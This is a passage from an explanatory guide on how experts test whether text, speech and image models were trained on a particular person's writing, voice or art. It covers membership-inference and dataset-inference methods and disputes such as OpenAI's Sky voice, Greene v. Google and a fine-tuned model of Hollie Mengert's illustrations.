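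$$\log\alpha+\mathrm{KL}(D_u\,\|\,D_{-u})<\bar T\le\alpha\,\chi^2(D_u\,\|\,D_{-u}).$$

KL and $\chi^2$ both measure how much the person's writing differs from the rest, and both are zero if it doesn't differ. People are therefore easier to detect if they contributed a large share of the data or write distinctively. The Enron set had 136 senders, whose emails carried names and signatures, while the Reddit set had more than 5,000 commenters.

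A training set written by one person should favour the test. If the novelist wrote eight of 5,000 novels in the set, $\alpha$ is 0.0016 and $\log\alpha$ is about −6.4, which reduces the lower bound. The upper bound also shrinks with $\alpha$. As her share approaches 1, $\log\alpha$ approaches zero and the penalty disappears. The news experiment suggests that stopping the training early wouldn't prevent detection, since the test reached 95% of its final AUC after 5% of the training. However, all of Kandpal and colleagues' training sets mixed many people's writing, so the advantage for clones is a prediction from an idealised model.

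User inference also can't show whether a model was trained on the novelist's own writing or on hired imitations, because training on good imitations will make her fresh prose more predictable too. To distinguish the two, the expert has to return to the sentences the novelist published.

### The Error Zone score

Ilić and colleagues' own test uses only the words a model fails to predict. Suppose one of the novels contains the sentence "The nets hung stiff as church linen." The expert runs it through the service's model and the base model, and marks each word where the service's model ranked a different word as most likely.

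| Next word | Service's top guess | Probability (service) | Probability (base) | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nets | wrong | 0.06 | 0.02 | +1.10 |
| hung | right | 0.55 | 0.50 | left out |
| stiff | wrong | 0.04 | 0.01 | +1.39 |
| as | right | 0.62 | 0.60 | left out |
| church | wrong | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.69 |
| linen | wrong | 0.03 | 0.01 | +1.10 |

The expert adds up the rises ($P=3.59$) and the falls ($N=0.69$). The Error Zone score is $P/N$, here about 5.2. Using a ratio keeps a passage from scoring high just because it is full of rare words, where probabilities swing widely in both directions. A score above 1 isn't enough to flag a passage. The expert sets the threshold using passages known not to be in the training data.

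The test leaves out correct guesses because training on a passage leaves most of its trace on the words the model found hard to predict, even if it still guesses them wrong afterwards. Each training step raises the correct word's score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that word. The push is 0.05 for a word at 0.95 and 0.98 for a word at 0.02.

On XSum, the share of training excerpts caught at an FPR of 1% depended heavily on the method of fine-tuning:

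| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

A flag on one excerpt has a likelihood ratio of 99 for a fully fine-tuned Llama-2 but only 1.5 for GPT-2 with a LoRA adapter, where it is almost worthless as evidence. This matters because a company that sells many voices has good reason to store each as a LoRA adapter. However, the experiment used only one LoRA setting, with a rank of 16, and the gap varies. On AG News, another news collection, the test identified 46.7% of the excerpts used to fine-tune a Llama-2 model with LoRA.

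The novelist can also test many excerpts, since her eight novels would yield over 6,000 passages of the length used in these experiments. If the test flagged 1.5% of 5,000 passages, it would flag 75, whereas an FPR of 1% predicts 50. Chance alone would rarely move the count by more than about 14, so even the weakest result in the table could provide evidence of training when combined across many passages. This calculation assumes that the passages are independent and that the 1% rate, measured on other texts, holds for her prose. Both assumptions are doubtful, and a small error in the rate could account for the 25 extra flags. The passages should at least be equally long, because the false alarms in one of Ilić and colleagues' checks were mostly short texts, averaging 94 tokens against 363 for innocent texts in general.

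### Windows and helpful contexts

Averages over a whole passage can also mislead because they include words typical of the whole training collection. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tracked 10 million tokens and found that the largest gains occurred on such words, and were just as common in texts outside the training set. If a village appears in all the novelist's books, for example, a model fine-tuned on some of them would predict its name far better in any of her pages, including those it never trained on.

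One test slides a window of a few tokens along the text and checks at each position whether the suspect model or a reference model predicts that stretch better. It counts the windows that favour the suspect model, regardless of the margin, and averages the result over several window sizes. If nine windows favour the suspect model by 0.2 and one favours the reference by 6, the average margin favours the reference, but the count favours the suspect nine to one. Across eleven collections, the test had an average AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the strongest earlier test, and a true positive rate of 14.6% at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 5.2%.

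If the expert can't identify the base model, they can use a test that needs no reference model. Lu, Chi and colleagues observed in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) that a model has little left to learn from a text it has already trained on. When they gave a fine-tuned model a little more training, its loss fell by 0.368 on new texts but only 0.125 on texts from its training set. An outsider can't train the service's model, so the test puts a helpful context before the text, such as a similar document or a copy with some words masked, and measures how much the model's prediction of the text improves. A small improvement suggests that the text was in the training set.

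The best version had an AUC of 0.942 on a collection of medical questions and answers, but its TPR was only 17% at an FPR of 1%. On news summaries, the TPR was 52%. Lu and colleagues assume that the base model had never trained on the texts in question, which is reasonable for a hospital's records but not for published novels. A base model that had memorized the novelist's third book would also gain little from a helpful context, even if no one had fine-tuned it on her work.

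### When the service returns only text

An expert who can't get a model's probabilities can estimate them by asking the same question many times. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) describes a method for this called SimMIA. It gives the model the opening words of a text and asks for the next word up to 100 times, then adds the correct word and does the same for the word after it. Exact matches are rare, so SimMIA also gives credit for replies close in meaning to the real word. It then repeats the process with unrelated text in front, because this tends to harm predictions of training texts more than predictions of new ones.

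*Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) describes WPMIA, which estimates the probability of the real word from the replies. Each reply gets a weight of $\exp((c-1)/\tau)$, where $c$ is its similarity in meaning to the real word and $\tau$ controls how quickly the weight falls as similarity drops. Suppose the real word is "stiff" and ten replies include "stiff" three times, "frozen" twice and five unrelated words. If "frozen" has a similarity of 0.8 and $\tau$ is 0.2, each "frozen" counts for 0.37, and averaging the ten weights gives an estimated probability of just under 0.4. The test averages the logarithms of these estimates over the passage, once with a prefix of known training texts and once with a prefix of texts known to be outside the training data, and compares the two averages.

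On short texts from Wikipedia, WPMIA reached an AUC of 0.91 for OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, 0.78 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.66 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. At a false positive rate of 5%, it identified 67%, 37% and 22% of the training texts respectively. These experiments looked for texts in the models' original training data. Finding the person's writing there would be of little use against the writing service.

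The method would be awkward to adapt to a model fine-tuned on one person's writing. With ten samples per word and three versions of the context, a 300-word passage takes 9,000 queries. The expert also needs some texts known to be in the training set, but the contents of that set are in dispute. When Niu and colleagues mislabelled six of their fourteen prefix texts, the AUC on one open model fell from 0.85 to 0.49, no better than guessing. It would be more practical to drop the prefixes and sample the next word from both the service and the general model its provider claims to use. The comparison would be noisy, but it would at least concern the fine-tuning data.

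### Successes that came from dates and topics

Many reported successes in membership inference may come from differences between the texts, such as when they were written, rather than from evidence that the model was trained on them. To test a method on a large model's original training data, researchers need texts from outside that data for comparison, and they have often used texts written after the model's cut-off, the date at which its training data end. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built "blind" classifiers that judge the texts without querying a model. These classifiers beat the best reported membership test on all eight published benchmarks they examined.

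Some benchmarks for membership tests compare older text with newer text, so a test that does well on them may be detecting only the age of the text. WikiMIA compares Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 with pages on events after the start of 2023. A classifier that counted words identified 94.7% of the older pages at a false positive rate of 5%, compared with 43.2% for the best test that used a model. BookMIA compares books that a GPT-3 model had memorised with books first published in 2023 or later. The word-counting classifier had an AUC of 0.914 on this benchmark, compared with 0.880 for the best membership test, and it still reached 0.803 when no author appeared in both its training and test data.

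Meeus and colleagues, in *SoK* (2024), pointed out the same flaw and tried to remove it by comparing scientific papers from the month before a cut-off with papers from the month after. According to Das and colleagues, the best membership test then caught 2.5% of the training papers while wrongly flagging 1% of the others, which is not much better than guessing. Searching the papers for a few words, without using the model, caught 2.7%.

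The objection applies directly to the text-only results on commercial models. They come from a benchmark by Yi and Li that pairs Wikipedia events from 2015 and 2016 with events from March to September 2025. A 2015 event may well be more predictable to a model than a 2025 one, even if the model never trained on that particular page. The objection applies less to the fine-tuning experiments, because Ilić's team and Lu's team each drew their training and outside texts from a single collection. Lu's team also checked their data with a word-counting classifier, whose AUC stayed between 0.485 and 0.536, close to the chance level of 0.5.

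A text-only classifier is less useful in the novelist's case, since it could always tell her from other writers by her style. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a control that would suit her better. The same test is run on the same data against a "blind" model with entirely different training data, and only the amount by which the suspect model's result exceeds the blind model's counts. The expert can make a blind model by fine-tuning the same base on comparable novelists but not on her. If her books stand out just as much under that model, the cause is her prose or the base model's knowledge of it, rather than the service's fine-tuning.

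### Ranking the novelist among 100 authors

The expert now scores the novelist and 99 comparable authors, using the average gain per token over the same number of equally long passages from each. Suppose the median author scores 0.06, the highest of the 99 scores 0.11 and she scores 0.14. The scores are positive because fine-tuning on fiction helps with most fiction. If the service had used none of these authors and nothing else set the novelist apart, each of the 100 would be equally likely to come first. The p-value, the probability of a rank at least as high as hers under that assumption, is

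$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of controls scoring at least as high}}{1+\text{number of controls}}=\frac{1+0}{1+99}=0.01.$$

If three controls had beaten her, $p$ would be 0.04. A longer lead can't push $p$ below 0.01, because $p$ depends only on her rank, and reaching 0.001 would take 999 controls. A $p$ of 0.01 also doesn't mean there is a 1% chance that the company is innocent. If 20 novelists each ran such a test against services that had never used their books, there would be an 18% chance that at least one of them came first.

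Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, explain when a rank gives a guaranteed error rate. If someone picks an item at random from $N$ alternatives, independently of the model's training, a model that wasn't trained on the item has at most a $k/N$ chance of ranking it among the top $k$. A news site that adds a random nine-digit number to each article meets this condition, which is why phrases planted in advance make good evidence. The novelist's case doesn't meet it, because the expert is testing her on the grounds that the service's pages sound like her. Whatever made them sound like her, including training on her imitators, would also raise her score.

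The choice of controls can reduce this problem. The rules for choosing the pool in a style comparison apply here too. The controls should also have published in the same years as the novelist and be about as famous, because base models predict the text of famous books better. Their texts should come from the same kind of e-book file as hers, or stray formatting could affect the scores. The expert has to fix the list before scoring anyone. If the service trained on some of the controls, their scores would rise and the novelist's would look less remarkable, which would favour the company.

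Zhang, Das and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection to the whole approach. Measuring the false positive rate would require training models without the disputed text and counting how many the test still flags. Scores on other texts are no substitute, because a model may happen to predict one particular text well without having trained on it. The objection seems right for a commercial base model, because outsiders know neither the data nor the training procedure and couldn't afford to repeat the training anyway.

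It is much weaker against a fine-tuned model. The expert could train a hundred models on different selections of other novelists' work and count how often the novelist still comes first. At the median price that Chakrabarty and colleagues paid, this would cost about $8,000, which includes far more generated text than the test needs. The service's actual settings and the rest of its data would remain unknown. A court could order the company to disclose them, but the same files would show directly whether her novels were in the training data.

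### Published and unpublished pages

Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many texts and compares those texts with similar ones the model can't have trained on. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) describes a case much like the novelist's, in which a writer suspects a developer has used published manuscripts and a trusted arbiter gets access to the model's token probabilities. The novelist's unfinished ninth novel could serve as the comparison text.

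Suppose the average gain is 0.14 per token on her eight published novels and 0.09 on her unpublished ninth. The service's model has then become better at predicting her prose in general, but her style alone doesn't easily explain the additional 0.05 on the published novels, because she wrote all nine books. A model fine-tuned on hired imitations should gain about equally on both, say 0.08. This comparison can therefore distinguish training on her books from training on imitations, which no measure of style could do. The distinction would be less clear if the company had trained on close paraphrases of her books.

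The two sets of pages must be alike in other respects, but a draft differs somewhat from a finished book. No editor has worked on it, and its characters are new, whereas the published novels may share characters. Zhang, Das and colleagues point out that publishing a book also leads other people to review, quote and discuss it, and a model can learn from what they write without training on the book itself. An expert can reduce this effect by leaving out the most quoted passages.

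*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes a related weakness, using the scenario of an auditor who presents such a test to a judge. The tests studied often flagged texts that closely resembled a training text but weren't in the training set. The company could demonstrate these false positives to the judge and discredit the auditor. The novelist's expert would be wise to claim only that the training set contained her novels or something very close to them, and not to name a particular page or chapter.

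*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) presents a version for services that return only text, motivated partly by earlier research showing that tests on single texts approach random guessing as training sets grow. The method isn't meant for cases where the developer trained on fewer than half of the texts in question. A company that used three of the novelist's eight books might therefore escape detection if the expert tested all eight together.

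### Verbatim recall and the latest novel

If a model recites a page of the novelist's third book, these statistics may not be needed to show that it was trained on that page. Zhang, Das and colleagues accept long recitation as sound evidence of training, since a model would almost never produce such a passage by chance. But as the Murakami experiment showed, the model may have learned the passage in its original training rather than from the fine-tuning set.

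Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues got very similar results when they repeated the Murakami experiment with five randomly chosen pairs of authors. Of the 81 books they tested, 80 were in Books3 or LibGen, two large collections of pirated books. About 90% of the recited passages longer than 150 words didn't appear in two huge collections of web text, which suggests that the models had learned from complete copies of the books.

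Meta released versions of Llama 3.1 from before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, which made it possible to see when the recall disappears and returns. The raw version recited readily, the assistant version hardly at all, and fine-tuning the assistant version on Murakami's writing restored most of the recall.

This also complicates the calibrated tests. If the reference model is an assistant that suppresses what it memorised, fine-tuning on any literature could raise the probability of famous published novels but not of an unpublished draft. The novelist's published books would then gain more probability than her unpublished ninth, even if the service had never used them. Equally famous controls help, as does a blind model fine-tuned on other novelists. For an openly released model, the expert can also use the raw version as the reference, since it should still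 retain the memorised text that assistant training suppressed.

The cleanest solution uses publication dates. Suppose the novelist's eighth book came out after the base model's cut-off. The base model can't have memorised it, so fine-tuning on Murakami can't make the model recall it. The expert compares the gain on the eighth novel with the gain on the ninth, and checks the result against other authors' novels from the same months, because the difference in dates could mislead here too. A much larger gain on the eighth would be strong evidence that the company had added the book, or text very close to it, in later training. Cut-off dates are sometimes vague, and companies update their models, so the expert should confirm that the base model can't already describe the plot. If the company's files stopped at the seventh novel, the expert would find no such difference, even though the model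 was a clone.

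## Testing a synthetic voice and the model behind it

Suppose the writing service adds a read-aloud feature, and its default voice sounds like the novelist, who narrated the audiobooks of all eight of her novels. Her expert has to work out whether the voice resembles hers and whether the speech model was trained on her recordings. Forensic speaker comparison addresses the resemblance. For the training, *Hearing the Whispers* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the first membership test for fine-tuned speech models that needs only the audio they produce.

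### From a recording to a score

A speaker-recognition system typically cuts a recording into very short slices, measures each slice's energy at different frequencies, and passes the measurements to a neural network. The network turns the whole recording into one list of numbers, called a voice embedding. *SLMIA-SR* (Chen, Zhang and Song, 2023) describes how developers train such networks on many speakers, so that recordings of the same person get similar embeddings and recordings of different people get dissimilar ones. The network can then compare recordings of people who weren't in its training data.

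To enrol a known speaker, the system averages the embeddings of several recordings. It then compares a new recording with that average, usually by cosine similarity, which is one minus the cosine distance used for writing style. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means more similar voices. Developers often summarise a system's accuracy by its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where it rejects genuine matches as often as it accepts false ones. That rate describes ordinary pairs of strangers, and may greatly understate the errors for two people whose voices listeners confuse.

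### Why the comparison needs similar voices

A similarity score is not a probability, so the expert has to convert a score $s$ into a likelihood ratio:

$$\mathrm{LR}(s)=\frac{p(s\mid\text{same speaker})}{p(s\mid\text{different speaker from the relevant population})}.$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that the service's voice scores 0.60 when compared with the novelist's. Average scores are 0.70 for two recordings of one narrator, 0.15 for the novelist and a randomly chosen woman narrator, and 0.45 for the novelist and a narrator whom listeners mistake for her. If each set of scores follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, a score of 0.60 is about 15,000 times as probable for the same speaker as for a random narrator, but only 1.9 times as probable as for a sound-alike.

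Sound-alikes are usually the right comparison, because people only complain about voices that sound like theirs. The expert should look for narrators of the novelist's sex, age and accent, including some whom listeners have confused with her.

As with writing style, the expert also needs scores from known clones of the novelist's voice and from speech models trained on similar narrators, because the service's voice is synthetic.

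### How recording and synthesis change the score

Differences in microphone, room, background noise or audio compression can lower the similarity score between two recordings of the same person, as can age, illness and mood. Shared equipment can raise the score between different people, so two narrators recorded in the same studio may seem more alike than they are. Short clips make the embedding unstable.

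Speech synthesis adds its own errors to a cloned voice. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that speech models struggle to reproduce detail above 4 kHz, where much of the sound of an "s" lies. A clone may therefore get a lower similarity score against its source than a second real recording of the same speaker would. But a developer could tune a voice to score well on a particular embedding network, just as developers can train a text model to pass an authorship test. Chen, Zhang and Song list speech synthesis as one way to make both recognition systems and human listeners accept a machine's voice as a real person's.

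The expert can reduce these problems by putting every recording through the same compression, using several embedding networks and including synthetic voices among the controls. The most useful controls would be clones of other narrators made with the same speech model.

### Copying a voice from a short sample

A close vocal match used to be better evidence of training than it is now. Early neural speech systems, such as Tacotron 2 and VITS, typically spoke only in the voices of a fixed set of speakers registered in advance. Current models accept a recording of a new speaker at the time of use. Cai and colleagues write the process as

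$$s_{\text{gen}}=\mathcal F(t_{\text{syn}},s_{\text{ref}};\theta),$$

where $t_{\text{syn}}$ is the text to speak, $s_{\text{ref}}$ is a short reference recording and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The weights stay the same when the user swaps one reference recording for another. The model has learned from many speakers how to carry a voice over to new words, so it doesn't need to train on each new person.

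The service could reproduce the novelist's voice without training a model on her, by storing ten seconds of her audiobook and attaching the clip to every request. Subscribers would always hear the same voice. But a clip that short can't contain every habit of a narrator who has recorded eight books. If the service's voice also matches the way she whispers or reads an angry child's dialogue, the company probably had more material than one sentence read in a flat tone. It could have used the extra recordings either for training or as reference clips.

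The company could also have hired a narrator who happens to sound like the novelist and trained the model on that narrator's voice with permission. A speaker-comparison score could be high then too.

### Asking a speech model to recite

Cai and colleagues' test is a form of membership inference. The auditor gives the model a recording as the reference and has it speak the recording's transcript. This query, called recitation, repeats the training task, in which these models learn to reconstruct a recording from its transcript and a piece of its audio. Any good model will produce roughly the same words in roughly the same voice, but a model trained on the speaker should match the recording more closely.

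The test comes in two versions, which differ in what the auditor wants to know.

| | Speaker-level test | Record-level test |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the fine-tuning data include any recordings of this person? | Did the fine-tuning data include this exact recording? |
| What the auditor needs | A few recordings of the person, which need not be the training recordings | The exact recording, its transcript, the identity of the base model and a copy of it to fine-tune |
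| AUC across the experiments | 0.84 to nearly 1 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| True positive rate at a 1% false positive rate (CosyVoice2 model, VCTK recordings) | 85% | 28% |

For the speaker-level version, Cai and colleagues normally used three recordings and repeated each query five times with different random settings. They joined the original recordings end to end, did the same with the model's recitations, and computed one voice embedding for each joined recording. The score is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. Joining the clips gives the network more speech for each embedding. On one model, XTTS-v2, this raised the AUC from 0.772 to 0.841 compared with averaging the embeddings of separate clips.

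The record-level version needs finer detail, because a voice embedding discards most of the timing and pitch movement that distinguish one reading of a sentence from another. It uses WavLM, a general speech network that produces a list of numbers for each short slice of audio at each of its 24 layers. The recitation may be faster or slower than the original, so the auditor aligns the two with a method called dynamic time warping. If $h_i$ describes slice $i$ of the original and $g_j$ describes slice $j$ of the recitation, the method finds the path

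$$\pi^\star=\arg\min_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}\bigl(1-\cos(h_i,g_j)\bigr).$$

The path $\pi$ pairs slices in order but may stretch or compress time. If the novelist holds a vowel for three slices and the model holds it for five, the path matches all five to her three. For each original slice, the test averages the matching slices of the recitation and records how similar the average is to the original. Without alignment, the record-level test did little better than guessing.

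A small classifier then processes the similarities in order, since a long run of close matches is stronger evidence than scattered ones. To train the classifier, the auditor fine-tunes a copy of the base model on other people's recordings and runs the test on that copy, where the auditor knows the right answers.

Recitation beat four other queries, including giving the model only the start of a recording and asking it to continue. For exact recordings on CosyVoice2, recitation had an AUC of 0.896, compared with 0.837 for the next best query, which changed some of the words.

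### What the speech experiments found

Cai and colleagues fine-tuned three openly available models, CosyVoice2, F5-TTS and XTTS-v2, on recordings from two collections. VCTK has 110 English speakers reading about 400 sentences each, and the British Dialect dataset has 120 speakers of six regional varieties. For each experiment, the researchers selected 50 speakers, fine-tuned the model on recordings by some of them (5,000 from VCTK or 3,000 from British Dialect), and held out the others.

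The speaker-level test was nearly perfect for CosyVoice2 and F5-TTS on the British Dialect recordings. Its weakest result was an AUC of 0.841 for XTTS-v2 on VCTK. For CosyVoice2 on VCTK, the test had a true positive rate of 85% at a false positive rate of 1%, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 85, compared with about 28 for a record-level flag on the same model.

With one recording of the speaker, the test detected about 47% of the people in the training data at a false positive rate of 1%. With seven to nine recordings, it detected about 95%. It detected 88% of men and 83% of women, so an expert should measure error rates on voices like the target's.

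The results also depended on which part of the model the developer fine-tuned. CosyVoice2 has a language model that plans the speech and a decoder that turns the plan into sound. The speaker-level test worked almost as well after fine-tuning only the decoder as after full fine-tuning, but its AUC fell to 0.728 after fine-tuning only the language model. A negative result is therefore weaker evidence if the service might not have fine-tuned the decoder. A company could also train with differential privacy, which limits how much any one recording can affect the weights. This lowered the AUC of both tests to between 0.52 and 0.54, though it usually makes the speech worse.

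These are strong results for a first test, but they don't yet cover the novelist's case, because the training sets contained many speakers and no experiment used a model fine-tuned on one person. Such a clone would presumably be easier to detect.

The choice of outsiders is a bigger problem. They came from the same collections as the training speakers, so differences in recording equipment couldn't reveal who was in the training set, but nobody chose them for sounding like a training speaker. A model fine-tuned on a narrator who resembles the novelist might also reproduce the novelist's recordings unusually well. The test clips for training speakers came at random from their recordings, so some may have been used in training. Someone with only new recordings might get a weaker result.

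Chen, Zhang and Song had earlier tested speaker-recognition systems with ten recordings per person, none of them from the training data. They correctly identified 10.2% of the people whose voices were in the training data, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Those systems only recognize voices, so the figure can't be applied to models that generate speech. But it shows that a test can sometimes work without any of the original recordings.

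### Testing the novelist's audiobooks

The novelist already has the transcripts she needs for the record-level test, because her audiobooks are readings of her books. She could also record chapters of the unpublished ninth novel in the same studio, and her expert could compare how closely the service's readings match the old and new recordings. A model trained on a similar narrator might imitate her voice well in both, but it would have no data on where she paused in a particular sentence of her third audiobook. If the service consistently matched the published recordings more closely, that would be much better evidence that the model was trained on them than any resemblance between the voices.

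Cai and colleagues ran a similar comparison in which all the outside recordings came from speakers who were also in the training set. The test still performed well above chance, and its true positive rate at low false positive rates was comparable to the main experiment's.

The expert would also have to check the base model. XTTS-v2's original training data included audiobook-style recordings, so a model built on it could have learned her readings before the service fine-tuned it. Running the same recitations on the unmodified base model would show how much of the difference existed before fine-tuning. Cai and colleagues didn't test this correction, but reference models are used for text for the same reason.

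The test also requires a service that accepts both a text and a reference recording. If the read-aloud feature offers only a fixed voice, the novelist can't use it for the test, and her expert would need the company's cooperation or a court order to query the speech model behind it.

### Scarlett Johansson and OpenAI's "Sky"

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a new talking version of ChatGPT. Many listeners thought one of its voices, Sky, sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI companion in the 2013 film *Her*. Johansson said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked her in September 2023 to voice the product and that she had declined. Altman contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration, and on the day of the demonstration he posted the single word "her". OpenAI withdrew Sky but denied imitating Johansson, saying the voice belonged to another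 professional actress speaking in her natural voice.

NPR commissioned a voice analysis from a laboratory at Arizona State University. The researchers used several models to compare Sky with the voices of about 600 professional actresses and found that Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky than 98% of the others were. Sky was slightly higher-pitched and slightly less breathy than Johansson's voice. In some of the models, Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's voices were closer to Sky than Johansson's was.

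The 98% figure is Johansson's rank among the actresses, not the probability that OpenAI used her voice. About 2% of the 600 actresses in the pool, or roughly a dozen, were at least as close to OpenAI's voice as she was. If OpenAI had picked an actress at random, Johansson would have ranked that high about one time in fifty. A clone of Johansson would almost always rank her that high, so the likelihood ratio for cloning over a random choice is up to 50.

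But companies don't cast voices at random. If OpenAI wanted a warm, friendly voice of the type Johansson had made famous, it was much more likely to choose someone who sounded like her, which would lower the ratio. The detailed rankings also fit the cloning theory somewhat poorly, because a clone should normally be closest to its source. Hathaway also scored high, and nobody took that as evidence that OpenAI had cloned her.

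Records were more informative than the acoustics. The Washington Post used documents, recordings and interviews with people involved in the casting to report that OpenAI hired the Sky actress in June 2023, months before Altman approached Johansson. Its reporters also listened to brief recordings of the actress's original voice test and found that her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. This is strong evidence that OpenAI did not build Sky from Johansson's recordings.

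It doesn't fully answer the claim that OpenAI wanted a voice like Johansson's. Altman's approach to Johansson and his "her" post are evidence about what the company found appealing. But the voice actress's agent said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film to the actress.

### David Greene and Google's NotebookLM

David Greene hosted NPR's *Morning Edition* for nearly a decade. Journalists and NotebookLM users told him that its male podcast voice sounded like him, and a reviewer at the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, had independently written that it "sounded eerily like" him. In his complaint, *Greene v. Google*, he argues that his voice could not appear in the podcasts "without having been in the training data in the first place". That inference is unsafe with current speech models, because Google could have used a short reference clip or trained on an actor with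 a similar voice. Greene also alleges, as a fallback, that Google deliberately made the voices similar, by whatever technical means.

The forensic firm's figure of 53% to 60% came from comparing Greene's recordings with the NotebookLM voice using four speaker-recognition models, which gave scores of 0.53, 0.56, 0.60 and 0.61. The firm presented these scores as percentages on a scale from −100% to 100% and described them as confidence that Google had trained on Greene's voice.

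The scores of 53% to 60% measure how similar the voices are, not the probability that Google used his voice. The midpoint of the scale is zero, so the scores also don't mean that the firm's tool did little better than a coin toss. The firm calls any score above 50% "relatively high" evidence that two samples come from the same speaker. It apparently applied that threshold to all four models, although different embedding networks can give quite different scores to equally similar voices.

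As controls, the firm compared the NotebookLM voice with four other male NPR hosts. The highest score was 0.35, for A Martínez, and the same recording of Martínez scored 0.34 against Greene. The NotebookLM voice was closer to Greene than to any of these hosts, which is evidence that it didn't simply have a generic public-radio sound.

Four hosts are too few to estimate an error rate, and the firm chose them because they worked at NPR, not because they sounded like Greene. The exhibit also doesn't compare Greene's recordings from different programmes with each other, which would show how a genuine match scores on these models. It includes no voice actors who resemble him and no synthetic voices of known origin. The scores are reasonable evidence that the voices are similar, but they can't show how Google made the voice. The firm's chief executive still expressed a "confident opinion" that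 Google had trained the model on Greene. The Philadelphia Inquirer said the suit alleged this without offering proof.

Greene's lawyers also submitted audio for listeners to compare. They uploaded excerpts from two episodes of his political programme *Left, Right & Center* to NotebookLM and had its male host discuss them. Listeners hear both voices on the same subjects, which may make the voices seem more alike. A fairer test would have Greene, the NotebookLM voice and several similar broadcasters read the same neutral text, without telling listeners who was speaking.

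Google's spokesperson, José Castañeda, called the allegations "baseless". Neowin reports that the company attributes the similarity to coincidence. Google has said it paid a professional actor for the voice.

Most of the court proceedings so far have concerned which court should hear the case and whether it can continue. Greene sued in a California state court in January 2026. Google moved the case to federal court in March. In its notice, *Greene v. Google Removal* (2026), Google argued that the case was a copyright dispute because Greene alleged that it had used copies of his recordings for training.

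Judge Charles Breyer disagreed and sent the case back to state court in July. He found that the claims concerned the voice NotebookLM produces, and that the alleged copying was only a means of producing it (*Order Granting Motion to Remand*, US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). He compared the dispute to an earlier one in which an advertiser hired a singer to imitate Bette Midler. He did not decide whether Google had imitated Greene or trained on the recordings. Coats reported that the state court rejected Google's request to dismiss the complaint at the outset in October, so the case continues.

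The most useful acoustic comparison now could come from an expert scoring the NotebookLM voice against both the actor and Greene, using the same models and similar recordings. Google's account would look much stronger if the actor scored 0.80 and Greene 0.57, but Google would have more to explain if the actor scored no higher than Greene. The contract, the studio recordings and the list of training files would be better evidence still, particularly since Google could have hired an actor and also trained the model on Greene.

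Greene can't run Cai and colleagues' test through NotebookLM's ordinary interface, because users can upload material for the hosts to discuss but can't supply a voice for the model to copy. With access to the underlying speech model, his expert could have it recite old *Morning Edition* broadcasts and compare the results with recordings Greene has never released.

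## Testing an image model for an artist's style

In 2022, the illustrator Hollie Mengert learned from an email that a stranger had fine-tuned an image model on her work. The email pointed her to a Reddit thread where a user had announced a model "inspired by Hollie Mengert's work" the day before. Andy Baio interviewed Mengert and the user, Ogbogu Kalu, for his article *Invasive Diffusion* (2022). Kalu was an engineering student in Canada who hadn't known her work until he helped another Reddit user who was getting poor results from training on it. He trained his model on 32 of her illustrations, which took about two and a half hours on a rented processor and cost less than $2. DreamBooth, the technique he used, can work with as few as three to five pictures.

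Kalu had published the model under Mengert's name, and users got the style by adding "holliemengert artstyle" to a prompt, so no test was needed to prove that it was trained on her work. How closely it matched her style was less certain. In the most popular comment on Reddit, a user assumed that people could now copy her style almost exactly. Mengert thought the model had picked up only surface features such as brush texture and colour, and she didn't recognise her own decisions in its characters.

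When Baio told Kalu that Mengert was unhappy, Kalu renamed the model "Illustration-Diffusion" and added a note that she wasn't affiliated with it. He said it was too late to change the trigger phrase because the model had learned it in training. A developer who wanted to hide the source could have left her name out of the model's name and trigger phrase from the start. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) reports that model-sharing sites host tens of thousands of customised image models and rely heavily on tags that users supply.

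An investigator with access to a fine-tuned image model can generate the same scenes with and without the artist's name in the prompt, then repeat this with the base model. If the name changes the style only in the fine-tuned model, someone very probably trained it with that name. If the name has no effect, that is only weak evidence against cloning, because the developer may have chosen a meaningless trigger word such as "sks" instead.

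Suppose the writing service also sells book covers in a "house style", and they look like the work of the illustrator who painted the covers of the novelist's eight books. The expert doesn't know the trigger and has to start from the pictures.

### Why style needs a set of pictures

A single cover can resemble the illustrator's work because it shows a harbour at dusk, which many artists have painted. An artist's pictures also differ from each other, so a generated picture may be in her style without being close to any one of them.

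In *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024) prompted an early version of the image model Stable Diffusion with the titles of 1,500 works by Vincent van Gogh and compared each result with the real painting. Few of the results were near-duplicates, but many had his brushwork and unblended colours. The researchers therefore define a style as a set of elements that often occur together across an artist's works. Under this definition, an investigator has to compare one set of pictures with another.

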